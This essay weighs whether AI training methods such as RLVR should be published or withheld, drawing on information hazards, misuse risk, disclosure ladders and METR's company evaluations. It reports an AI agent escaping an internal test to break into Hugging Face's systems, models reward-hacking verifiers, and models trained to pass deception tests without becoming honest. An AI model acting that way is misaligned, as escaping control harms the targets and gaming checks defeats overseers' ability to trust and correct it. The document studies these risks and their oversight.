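Restricting publication could also give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI, as Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) warned in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*.

*On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) contains the transcript of a speech that Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, gave at the United Nations in 2026. LeCun argues that people increasingly get their information through AI systems, that every such system is biased, and that cultural diversity and democracy will suffer if a handful of companies in the United States and China control them all. He proposes a shared open model that many countries train together, each keeping its own data. He compares restricting access to AI for security reasons with restricting the printing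 press in the 15th century. At a trade fair in Paris that June, he made the argument more briefly, saying "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no" when he criticised American limits on foreigners' access to Anthropic's latest models (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

Konwinski objects above all to private companies deciding which research others may do. He cites an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when users appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski thinks the company should never have assumed that the decision was its to make. He offers the early internet as the alternative, since its designers kept the basic protocols open so people could build on them without asking permission. In *The AI frontier is closing*, Heath (2026) reports that researchers at Open Frontier, a meeting convened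 by Konwinski's Laude Institute, shared the worry that talent, computing and data were collecting in a few closed laboratories.

LeCun and Konwinski are mainly concerned with access to models and computing power. Their argument applies less well to papers on training methods, which give readers knowledge but no processors. The company with the most processors can also use a published method on the largest scale, and it can read university papers without publishing anything in return. Konwinski recognises this problem and says academic work should not exist solely to improve private companies' products. He proposes a research commons, funded by governments and philanthropists, with enough computing power of its own to work at the scale of the leading companies' models. Without such a commons, publishing methods mainly helps groups that already have some hardware.

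In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi accepts that open models could spread power more widely and help academic research, but thinks commercial interests largely drive the argument for them. Participants in LeCun's joint training project, for example, include the chip makers NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, which stand to sell more processors if more organisations train models. The argument may still be right, but these interests are a reason to examine it as closely as a closed company's case for secrecy.

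### Progress from shared ideas

RLVR developed through open exchange. It builds on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google published in 2017. Most RLVR methods start from DeepSeek's GRPO. Researchers at universities and other companies found weaknesses in GRPO, such as computation wasted on groups of answers that all get the same score, and published fixes that DeepSeek could also use.

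Google received little direct payment for the transformer. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, told reporters covering Ioannidis's study that companies now treat the transformer paper as a cautionary tale. The rest of the field gained from the transformer largely because Google received so little for it. According to Roughly Daily, a blog that reproduces part of *Science*'s article on the study, Chinese firms consistently published more papers than American ones.

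Secrecy can also hold back safety work. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post based on several accounts, concludes with confidence that leading AI companies keep some of their safety research internal, but its conclusions about why are much less certain. If one company learns that a certain reward teaches models to bluff and does not tell anyone, other developers may make the same mistake.

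The weakness of this argument is that shared ideas also speed up the development of risky systems. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley who also commented on Ioannidis's study, worries that AI research could have this effect whether companies publish it or keep it secret. Her concern is a reason not to assume that secrecy is safe, but it also shows that not everyone sees faster progress as a benefit.

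### Whether disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

Some supporters of openness argue that publication reduces misuse. They borrow the idea from computer security, where researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker first and the public later. After OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers needed access to such models to guard against malicious use. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that an attacker could easily do the same. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether the reasoning used for software flaws also applies to AI research.

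Shevlane and Dafoe's framework starts with what attackers would gain from a publication. They gain little if they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from other attackers, or if they cannot apply it, perhaps because they lack the skill or money. Those who gain most are capable enough to use the research but not to come up with it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone." The zone differs for each part of a publication. A new insight helps highly skilled groups, code helps less skilled ones, and weights help people who cannot afford the training.

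Defenders, too, benefit only if they lacked the knowledge and can use it. The balance between attackers and defenders then depends on how many people will work on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it. These factors favour publishing software flaws. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. The case is weaker for physical locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system. The case is weaker still for nuclear engineering, since a centrifuge design does not help anyone build better shelters against nuclear weapons.

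Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often resembles the lock problem because it exploits social habits. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no update can change the fact that people recognise each other by voice. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but it could require monitoring calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

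They do not discuss reinforcement learning, but their framework shows why a general training method cannot be patched. When someone uses GRPO to train a harmful model, the algorithm is working as intended, so there is nothing to repair, and it runs on a private copy that its inventors cannot change. Defenders have to protect the target instead, so whether the method favours them or attackers depends on what the model does. If the model finds flaws in software, the software's developers can fix them, and might find them first with a model trained the same way. If it helps someone develop a pathogen, defenders need vaccines and early detection, and cheaper training helps much less with those.

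The framework also weakens a common excuse for publishing, that another team would soon have released the same idea. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to consider what would happen if the whole field followed the same rule. They also recommend judging a line of research as a whole, including what others are likely to build on it. A single RLVR paper may cut the cost of training by only a fifth, but five such cuts, if they combined fully, would reduce it by about two-thirds.

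Supporters of open science can accept all of this and still favour publication, because Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately consider only security. They leave out scientific progress, economic growth and public involvement in research, and acknowledge that these benefits may outweigh the harm. They also note that openness lets outsiders see some of what laboratories are working on, which people need in order to hold those laboratories to account.

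Konwinski replies that safety is "error correction", not secrecy. In his view, medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. His argument is most convincing for accidents, where the fault lies in the technology and its developers can fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe also distinguish accidents from deliberate misuse in an appendix on unintended harm. For example, if RLVR teaches a model to answer questions it should decline, researchers who know the training method can look for a better reward, and every developer can adopt it, much like a software patch. But this fix does nothing to stop someone who deliberately trains a model for harm.

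LeCun instead calls the danger very widely overstated. In The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast interview, he also dismissed the idea that training language models on more data and inventing "new tweaks on RL" would lead to superintelligence. Someone who holds that view has little reason to keep the tweaks secret. Events in July 2026 make it harder to dismiss the risk of cyberattacks. As Hammersley recounts, an AI agent running on OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and spent about two and a half days breaking into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI keeps its most capable systems closed, so secrecy did not prevent the attack. Outsiders could study it in detail because Hugging Face published a technical timeline.

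Konwinski, unlike LeCun, takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and does not argue for openness regardless of the danger. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest a way that people with that view might accept some restrictions. They propose established institutions and procedures for deciding what to publish, partly so that a laboratory cannot use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep its advances to itself.

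## The case for withholding methods, for safety or for commercial advantage

Researchers may keep a training method private because they worry that others would use it to cause harm. Companies often do so to keep competitors from using it. A company may have both motives, but they imply different rules about who may see a method and how long it stays private. Someone worried about harm might show a method to a competitor's safety team but never publish it. A company protecting its lead would refuse competitors at first but could publish once the method no longer gave it an advantage.

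### Information hazards

The safety argument for secrecy starts from information hazards, the risks that come from spreading true information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes them by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The closest equivalent in RLVR research is working code. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even when the details are withheld. One of Bostrom's examples is the idea of growing bacteria along a gradient of antibiotic so that they evolve resistance, which may be all the guidance a trained person needs. Similarly, someone who learns that a model's weights move in nearly a straight line during RLVR has most of Wei and colleagues' shortcut.

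Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which someone increases a risk merely by pointing to information that is already public. An attacker has to search through many possible ways to do harm to find the ones that work. A survey that ranked published RLVR shortcuts by how much they save would reveal no secrets, but it could spare a malicious reader a lot of testing. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention, because people who notice an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom notes that the memoir *Spycatcher* became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A researcher who quietly leaves a method unpublished therefore gives away less than a company that announces it has a method too dangerous to share.

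Bostrom's discussion of military research suggests that withholding a method after developing it may be too late. A country that invents a new weapon also creates information that its enemies can steal or copy. If secrecy can't keep it more than about one generation of weapons ahead, inventing faster doesn't lengthen its lead and only brings both sides to more destructive weapons sooner. Such a country might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. Some AI safety researchers reach a similar conclusion about their own field. They would usually rather work on something else than produce a result too risky to publish, because it could leak.

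In the same paper, Bostrom separates the two motives for secrecy. Information creates an enemy hazard when it strengthens someone who may want to harm us, and a competitiveness hazard when it strengthens a competitor, who may intend no harm. A company's loss of intellectual property is a competitiveness hazard. A leaked training method could create both hazards, but people outside the company have reason to fear only the first. Bostrom does not estimate how common or serious these harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of openness. He therefore explains how publication could do harm but does not establish that researchers should withhold anything in particular.

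### Delaying publication for security

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold AI findings for security reasons. The report had 26 authors from universities, companies and non-profit groups, including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later helped found Anthropic. Its main concern was that AI lowers the cost of attacks by doing work that once required skilled people, so more attackers can afford them and can repeat them more often against more targets. Sharing every new algorithm by default gives those attackers better tools. A cheaper RLVR method lowers the cost of making a model, not the cost of using one.

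The report used the delayed disclosure of software flaws as a precedent. Nobody can patch a general training method, so a delay would help only if potential targets used the time to strengthen their defences. If a method has been tested only on mathematics, it is hard to know which targets to warn.

Brundage and colleagues suggested several ideas for further study. One was to assess risks before publication in areas of special concern, such as digital security. Most RLVR papers would fall outside those areas. Other ideas were to offer a capability as an online service without revealing how it works, and to share some results only with selected organisations. They did not expect limits on the spread of code to succeed fully by themselves, because some researchers would not comply and attackers with enough money and motivation could steal the code. They thought less capable attackers would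 be easier to stop through a mixture of better security, careful disclosure and greater awareness of the threat.

The report also warned companies not to cite misuse as an excuse for more secrecy than necessary when their real concern was competition. It observed that when AI researchers withheld results in 2018, they usually did so to protect intellectual property. It said that those who changed their publication practices should explain why publicly, so that others could judge those reasons.

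### Keeping nearly all AI research private

Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, would withhold much more. In 2024 a few of them argued that almost every idea or result about AI should be shared only among trusted alignment researchers. They worried less about criminals with cheap models than about a company building a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost everything, before anyone knew how to control it.

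On this view, alignment researchers have to finish before the people who are trying to make AI more capable, so a publication that speeds up alignment research can still set them back if it helps capability research more. Capability researchers are far more numerous and have more money, so a published idea will probably be read by more people who want to build stronger systems than people who want to control them. Very little research helps alignment alone, because people who understand a model better can also improve it more easily. Supporters add that alignment researchers may be unusually good at finding the ideas they need, in which case they would benefit less from reading other people's work.

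They argued that repeating a public idea still draws attention to it, a point Bostrom also made, and that even a paper's tiny push in the wrong direction is worth avoiding. They accepted that secrecy would slow alignment research but thought it would still help overall, because alignment needs a longer series of steps that must be done in order. They made exceptions for some theoretical work, such as research on what goals an AI system ought to have, which capability researchers would find harder to use. There was no good system for sharing results privately, so many researchers would have to keep their results to themselves.

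Applied consistently, this policy would stop the publication of nearly all RLVR research. It would first rule out papers on efficiency methods, since their purpose is faster training, and then most papers on training diagnostics, since developers use these to rescue or abandon failing runs.

Other alignment researchers objected that the argument assumes their field knows much more than it does. The largest companies are ahead of everyone else and keep much of their work secret, so outsiders cannot see the most advanced research and tend to overestimate how new their own ideas are. Capability researchers also have plenty of untested ideas but don't know which ones work, so they mostly ignore suggestions without experimental evidence.

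This reply is good for a speculative essay but much weaker for an efficiency paper, which supplies the evidence that speculative ideas lack. One critic of the strict policy made an exception for this kind of result, saying that someone who finds a cheap trick that improves training, and confirms it with small or medium-sized experiments, should reconsider publishing it. Wu and colleagues' way of choosing questions fits this description well. The critic doubted that anyone would produce such a result by accident while studying safety, since testing a faster training method is already capability research.

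Secrecy could also harm alignment research more than capabilities research. A capabilities researcher who changes a training method can check whether the model's score improves. Many alignment questions have no such test, so researchers depend on criticism from colleagues to find their mistakes. Newcomers need to read existing work before they can contribute, and academics need publications to keep their jobs. If alignment researchers stopped publishing, companies would continue to improve their models using their own staff and unpublished results, while alignment, the smaller field, would lose most of its readers and critics.

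### How much safety research speeds up AI

A capability externality is a gain in what AI systems can do that comes as a side effect of safety research. People who think these gains are small usually rely on rough arithmetic. If 10% of AI researchers work on safety, and each speeds up capabilities a tenth as much as a full-time capability researcher, together they add about 1% to overall progress. The real figure may be lower, because progress also depends on computing power and additional researchers partly duplicate one another's work. One estimate based on this reasoning is that the acceleration is below 1%, even if no safety researcher worries about externalities.

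The estimate can be extended to compare harm with benefit. The same reasoning assumes that speeding up capabilities by a month does ten times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month does good:

harm ÷ benefit = share of researchers in safety × their relative effect on capabilities × relative harm

With the figures above, this is 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.1, so the harm cancels a tenth of the benefit. Avoiding every project with a possible externality would then not be worthwhile, because researchers would have to abandon many useful topics to prevent a small loss.

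The least certain number is how much safety researchers advance capabilities compared with capability researchers. Some people in the debate think the two groups advance capabilities about equally, in which case the harm would equal the benefit. Others believe the best alignment researchers contribute ten times as much, because they have thought harder about where AI is going, which would make the harm ten times the benefit. Nobody has measured this effect directly.

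Averages can also hide rare results with very large effects. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method in which a reward model scores the answers. Safety researchers at OpenAI helped develop RLHF as a first step towards training models to do what people want. It also made chatbots more useful, and OpenAI used it in ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 drew a lot of money into the industry. One critic estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

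Defenders of the work reply that training on well-written example conversations would have produced nearly as good a chatbot. They think ChatGPT caused a sensation mainly because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how much language models had already improved. One developer of RLHF guessed that their own work on it and on early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Both figures are guesses about what would have happened otherwise. Still, the case shows why a long record of harmless publications is weak evidence about the next one. If a few results account for most of the effect, researchers could publish many minor papers without trouble and still do serious harm with a major one.

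If researchers hold back improvements and companies later adopt them all at once, AI could advance suddenly, leaving people less time to respond. Suppose that publishing a set of methods brings AI forward by a year, but slower progress afterwards gives back half a year. If safety research is twice as productive in that later period, when researchers can study more dangerous systems directly, the half year gained is worth as much as the year lost. Opponents of early release argue that adopting these improvements early is itself capability progress, which may attract investors and lead to further discoveries. The argument for early release also assumes that somebody else would soon find the methods.

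### Weighing each paper separately

A less sweeping approach is to decide paper by paper. In 2023, two researchers argued for this in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. They concluded that no general rule was possible and that the decision should depend on how much a result advances alignment relative to capabilities.

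They described several ways better understanding can improve capabilities. A finding may directly reveal a better design, although they knew of no case where attempts to make a network more interpretable had also made it more capable. It may inspire other people, as when two papers on improving models cited interpretability research as a main motivation. It may also help developers test changes faster, which is the main way training diagnostics would contribute. The researchers expected tools to become more useful for capabilities as they became more useful for safety. If they are right, the harmlessness of today's weak diagnostics is little evidence of what better ones would do.

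The test can be written as a ratio:

ratio = safety gain ÷ capability gain

Researchers publish if the ratio is higher than X, the number of days of safety progress needed to make up for bringing more capable AI forward by one day. The table uses invented gains, measured in days of progress, and sets X at 10 to match the assumption above about relative harm.

| Paper | Safety gain (days) | Capability gain (days) | Ratio | Decision |
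|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency method, first estimate | 2 | 1 | 2 | Withhold |
| Efficiency method, if large companies already have something similar | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | Publish |
| Diagnostic, first estimate | 6 | 0.5 | 12 | Publish |
| Diagnostic, if it also prevents many failed runs | 6 | 1 | 6 | Withhold |

The first estimates support publishing the diagnostic and withholding the efficiency method, as most people would expect. Both decisions reverse when the estimated effects on capabilities change, even if the safety gains stay the same. The diagnostic is worth publishing only if it brings capabilities forward by less than 0.6 days, so doubling the first estimate would reverse the decision. The efficiency method is worth publishing only below 0.2 days, a fifth of its first estimate. Researchers disagree by a factor of 100 about safety work in general, so they are unlikely to estimate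 the effects of a single paper this precisely.

The choice of X matters just as much. Someone who set it at 1 would publish in all four cases, and someone who set it at 30 would publish in none. The test is therefore more useful for finding where two reviewers disagree than for settling the disagreement. They might differ about how much the method helps large companies, how much outside safety researchers would gain from it, or how bad faster progress would be.

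Authors are also poor judges of their own work, since they gain from publishing and can easily persuade themselves that the capability gain is small. Some safety researchers therefore prefer a stricter rule, under which a safety project should produce no measurable improvement in general capabilities, such as efficiency or accuracy on standard tests. An RLVR efficiency method fails this rule by definition. A diagnostic passes if it only reveals a problem, but fails if the paper also uses it to cut training time. The rule is easier to apply than the ratio, but it would reject a paper with large safety benefits and a trivial saving. Critics also point out that reliable and honest models are easier to sell, so even research that leaves test scores unchanged can bring in money for further development.

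The ratio measures progress across the whole field, which suits people who fear superintelligence. It is less suitable for assessing misuse, because a method might add nothing to what the largest companies can do but let a group with little money afford a training run. People concerned about such a group would need to estimate separately how much the method would help it.

As a middle course between full publication and silence, the 2023 proposal recommended first showing results that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people, since it is easy to widen the circle later and almost impossible to take a paper back. It also gave a reason for caution about diagnostics that is unrelated to efficiency. If researchers publish every test for deception, developers may train their models to pass those tests without making them honest. Keeping some tests private would preserve an independent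 check. Developers could also train models to pass published tests for reward hacking without stopping the behavior.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Companies have less trouble deciding what to withhold, because they can ask whether a competitor would want it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises the report, in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, and said the company wanted to protect its edge in AI.

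*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) gives further details of the same report. DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, so that competitors would not benefit from its research. Researchers found it particularly hard to publish commercially valuable techniques or studies that could expose weaknesses in the company's products. DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community.

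Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the change marked the end of an era of openness. She doubted that DeepMind would now release a project as important as AlphaFold, its protein structure prediction system, as readily as it once had. AlphaFold may be a poor example, since the reported embargo covers generative AI. A cheaper way to run RLVR on Google's language models is much closer to what the embargo would cover.

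OpenAI and Anthropic were already withholding training methods before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) became a standard part of training. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the training method out of the technical report, citing both competition and safety. Anthropic gave a safety reason that same month, saying that it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up AI progress. Anthropic's policy also keeps useful methods from competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much weight the company gives each consideration.

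### Departures from DeepMind

A company that restricts publication may find it harder to keep researchers who want to publish. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Its share of all such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers suggested that the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

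The figures cannot show that the rules caused the departures. They begin about two years before the *Financial Times* report, and Nolan gives DeepMind's hiring ratios only for the start and end of that period, so they do not show whether the decline sped up after the rules changed. Competition may well have caused both the rules and the departures. The success of ChatGPT gave Google a reason to hide its methods and gave competitors the money to hire Google's staff.

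Current and former employees gave Nolan other explanations, including large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Some researchers also disliked the shift from open-ended science to improving Google's Gemini models. That shift is hard to separate from the publication rules, because a company that turns research into products has more to lose by publishing it.

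The destinations of people who left DeepMind also suggest that secrecy alone did not drive them away. In the year before the analysis, 25% of them went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, neither of which is known for publishing its training methods. Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left in 2025, the highest ratio Nolan reports for that year. Researchers who object to secrecy may have gone to universities or started companies, but Zeki's figures do not include reasons for leaving.

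Stronger evidence would come from comparing DeepMind researchers whose papers the company delayed with similar colleagues whose papers it did not delay. The closest available figures are by specialism. People who worked on language models and related systems made up 19.2% of those who left and 15.6% of those who joined. An embargo on generative AI papers probably affected these researchers most, but they were also the ones competitors most wanted. The AlphaFold2 team lost 13 of the 29 people who wrote its best-known paper, even though the reported embargo concerned a very different subject.

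### Whether commercial secrecy also improves safety

A method kept inside a company is unavailable to criminals, whatever the company's reason. Someone concerned only about misuse could therefore welcome DeepMind's embargo, at least for methods that would have helped attackers. But the benefit is limited because a company chooses what to withhold by its commercial value. It might embargo a harmless method that makes a chatbot cheaper to run, and release a method with a dangerous application that none of its competitors would pay for.

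A six-month delay is also the wrong length for safety. In a commercial race, a method may be of little use to competitors after six months, but it can be just as useful to an attacker as it was on the first day. A delay chosen for safety would last until defenders were ready, which might take a few weeks for a software flaw and many years for a biological threat.

People who fear superintelligence have less reason to welcome commercial secrecy, because the readers they worry about most are the companies with the most computing power, and a company that keeps a method secret still uses it. Secrecy may slow that company's competitors, which could slow the field as a whole. But a researcher who withholds a result to delay dangerous AI would want the leading company not to have it either.

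Employees also take secrets with them when they change companies. Bostrom lists hiring a competitor's employees among the ways companies obtain valuable information. Three of DeepMind's main competitors hired about 60% of the people who left it, including 21% who went to Meta. Contracts may forbid these employees to take code or documents, but it is much harder to stop them from using what they remember about which experiments worked. An embargo could therefore keep a method from universities and independent safety researchers for longer than from the companies it was aimed at.

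Companies may harm safety most by withholding studies that expose weaknesses in their products, rather than by withholding methods. Such studies help users decide how far to trust a product and help other developers look for the same fault. A study might show, for example, that RLVR had taught a reasoning model to answer questions it should decline. A company withholding the study for safety might publish it once the problem was fixed, but one acting for commercial advantage has a reason to withhold it for as long as it would embarrass the company or help competitors sell against it. The researchers who spoke to the *Financial Times* described difficulty publishing this kind of work as well as valuable techniques.

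Outsiders could judge these decisions better if companies gave a reason for each paper they held back, in the spirit of Brundage and colleagues' general recommendations on publication practices. A public list of embargoed titles would show competitors and attackers which ideas the company thought most valuable, so an independent reviewer might have to read it instead.

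## The case for disclosing evidence while restricting methods

Some researchers and companies would publish evidence about how a model learned and how it behaves, but restrict the instructions for training it. The evidence might include the kinds of task that earned a reward, the tests the model failed, and diagnostics such as a growing gap between reward and accuracy. The instructions are the update rule, the settings and the code. Someone who relies on a reasoning model for medical questions needs to know whether RLVR has taught it to answer when it should decline, but does not need the instructions for training one.

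Anthropic takes this position on its own models in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the material could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives selected outsiders deep access to the material and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The public then depends on those outsiders having enough access and being free to report what they find.

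### The disclosure ladder

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) develops a version of this view for research papers. It proposes that safety researchers release their code, data, checkpoints and tests by default. Where a full release would expose trade secrets or help people cause harm, researchers can use a four-level "disclosure ladder".

At L0, researchers publish their code, the data they can legally share, their evaluation pipeline, their overall results and a summary of what remains uncertain. At L1, they publish the same material but redact prompts, weights or attack details that would give readers new capabilities, and they record why they redacted them. At L2, they share the sensitive material with vetted outsiders, who try to replicate or break the result under agreed terms. At L3, they announce at once that the material exists and explain why they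 are holding it back, then release it when the risk has fallen or safeguards are ready. Navaie designed the ladder for safety research and does not include training methods in the L1 redactions, so anyone using it for an RLVR shortcut would have to add the method.

Navaie compares the approach with drug trials. Drug companies do not publish the steps for making a drug, but they do publish trial protocols, side-effect data and statistical analysis plans. Doctors can use these to judge whether a drug works and what harm it does. For a language model, the equivalent would be a record of which tests the developers planned, how they analysed the results and what they found.

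This comparison works better for a finished model than for a training method. Another team can repeat a drug trial with the manufacturer's tablets without knowing how to make them, and anyone with access to a model can likewise test whether it declines questions it can't answer. But a claim that a method cuts training costs fivefold is about the process, and testing the finished model won't confirm it. Drug companies are also less secretive than the comparison suggests. Their patents often describe how to make a compound, and regulators can inspect their manufacturing records before approving a drug. A general-purpose AI model needs no comparable approval in the United States or the EU, although EU law requires providers to document their training for the authorities.

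### An invented paper at each level

Suppose a university group finds a way to cut an RLVR run on its model from 1,000 processor-hours to 200 while reaching the same test score. The group has also developed a diagnostic that warns when a model is starting to hack its reward. It tried the diagnostic on 40 runs, 20 of which ended in reward hacking. The diagnostic gave a warning in 17 of those 20 runs and a false alarm in 3 of the other 20.

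| Level | What the group releases | To whom and when | What a reader can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, public | The method, all code and data, and the logs and test results of the 40 runs | Everyone, on publication | Both claims, by repeating the training |
| L1, public with redactions | The diagnostic's code, the logs and the test results, but not the update rule or training code | Everyone, on publication | The 17 correct warnings and 3 false alarms, and whether the diagnostic works on the reader's own runs, but not the fivefold saving |
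| L2, controlled access | The L1 material, plus the full method and training code for the replicators | The public part to everyone; the rest to two vetted teams under an agreement | What saving the two teams found, if the reader trusts them |
| L3, delayed release | A notice that the method exists and why the group is withholding it, then everything | The notice now; the rest on a set date or once safeguards exist | Nothing about the method until its release, then both claims |

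The group can combine levels of disclosure. It might publish the diagnostic in full, give the method to two replication teams, and set a date for reconsidering wider release. Readers could then use the diagnostic immediately and would soon learn whether anyone else had reproduced the saving. This combination comes closest to publishing evidence while restricting methods.

Someone has to fund the replication. Checking the saving takes at least one ordinary run and one fast run, which together use 1,200 processor-hours. Three runs of each, to allow for chance, would use 3,600. Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. Such checks seem rare at present. In Navaie's pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample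 is too small to give a precise rate, but it suggests that the vetted replicators on whom L2 depends would need new funding and new institutions.

Readers who see only the L1 material also have to worry that the group might later change the method it claims to have tested. Navaie recommends publishing hashes, short digital fingerprints that change whenever a file changes. If the group publishes a hash of the withheld code, anyone can use it to confirm that the code released later is the same, though the hash does not show that the code works.

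Even the most restricted version reveals that a much cheaper method exists, and the logs could reveal more. For example, if the saving comes from generating fewer answers to easy questions, a log of how many answers the model wrote to each question would reveal this. The group would have to remove those entries, but the diagnostic might need them, in which case the group could not release it without also revealing the speed-up.

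### Who decides what to withhold

Navaie proposes that a committee approve each restriction. Its members would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert. They would record who could misuse the material and how, the harm that could plausibly result, whether redaction or controlled access would help, the level of restriction they chose, and when they would reconsider it. A public log would show what kinds of material they had withheld and who had signed the decision. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a second committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would then review it.

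These rules would make it harder to withhold a paper without explanation, but they do not deal well with commercial secrets. Navaie accepts commercial confidentiality as a legitimate reason to use the ladder, yet the committee's form covers only misuse. A company that withholds an RLVR method to stay ahead of competitors may have no harm to describe. It would have to either leave the form incomplete, which Navaie treats as grounds for refusing the restriction, or present a commercial decision as a safety measure. A company's own safety team may also replace the outside expert when the knowledge is proprietary, although a named outside reviewer must still take part when the paper claims to reduce a serious risk.

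The code also covers only safety claims. If the university group claimed its diagnostic reduced the risk of deceptive behaviour, Navaie would expect independent replication or adversarial testing. The fivefold saving is not a safety claim, so the group would not have to let anyone check it. Navaie describes the code as a proposal that still needs testing, and expects a company that adopts it alone to bear costs its competitors avoid. Conferences could remove that disadvantage by requiring independent checks before accepting safety papers.

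### METR's questionnaire

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has tried to inform the public about AI companies without publishing their secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part in its *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026), which examined the risk that AI companies could lose control of their systems. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the project, later explained in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) how METR had gathered its information and what it had been unable to ask.

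METR first worked out the argument it wanted to make about risk, then wrote a questionnaire to collect the facts it needed. Each question had to be obviously connected to misalignment risk. METR's contacts passed the answers up through their companies, where lawyers and communications staff reviewed them before sending an official reply. The companies could redact whatever they chose. For months, only a small group inside METR could see and discuss all the information. Once METR had agreed the redactions, it could talk to more people, who raised considerations the small group had not discussed.

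This process worked for dangers METR already had in mind. For example, METR asked whether any model's design let it think in "neuralese", an internal form that people cannot read, instead of English. All four companies said none did. But METR could not make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail", which might have led to questions nobody had thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to auditing a building's security by asking the owner about doors that might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints.

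This kind of questionnaire could easily miss an unfamiliar RLVR method. Suppose a company cut costs by training mainly on tasks with a simple verifier, and the model learned to exploit flaws in the verifier. If METR asked whether the company had tested for reward hacking, the company could truthfully answer yes. METR would probably not learn about the choice of tasks unless it already suspected a problem there.

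Secrecy also made it harder for METR's staff to help one another. In a note to *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra recalls METR's first exercise inside a company, in which a single employee looked for weaknesses. For three weeks he could not hint to his own manager how it was going.

METR got more information when it reviewed individual company reports. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also had a draft of an internal review and replies to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where private evidence had influenced its conclusions, so readers could at least tell which conclusions they had to take on trust.

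### What embedded evaluators may publish

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Such access could solve part of the problem Cotra describes, since an evaluator who finds something odd can investigate it without having planned the question months earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he heads, to giving such evaluators continuing access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

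In October 2026, Anthropic opened its offices to six METR evaluators and could not veto their conclusions, according to the French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). A month later, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law require embedded evaluators at frontier companies.

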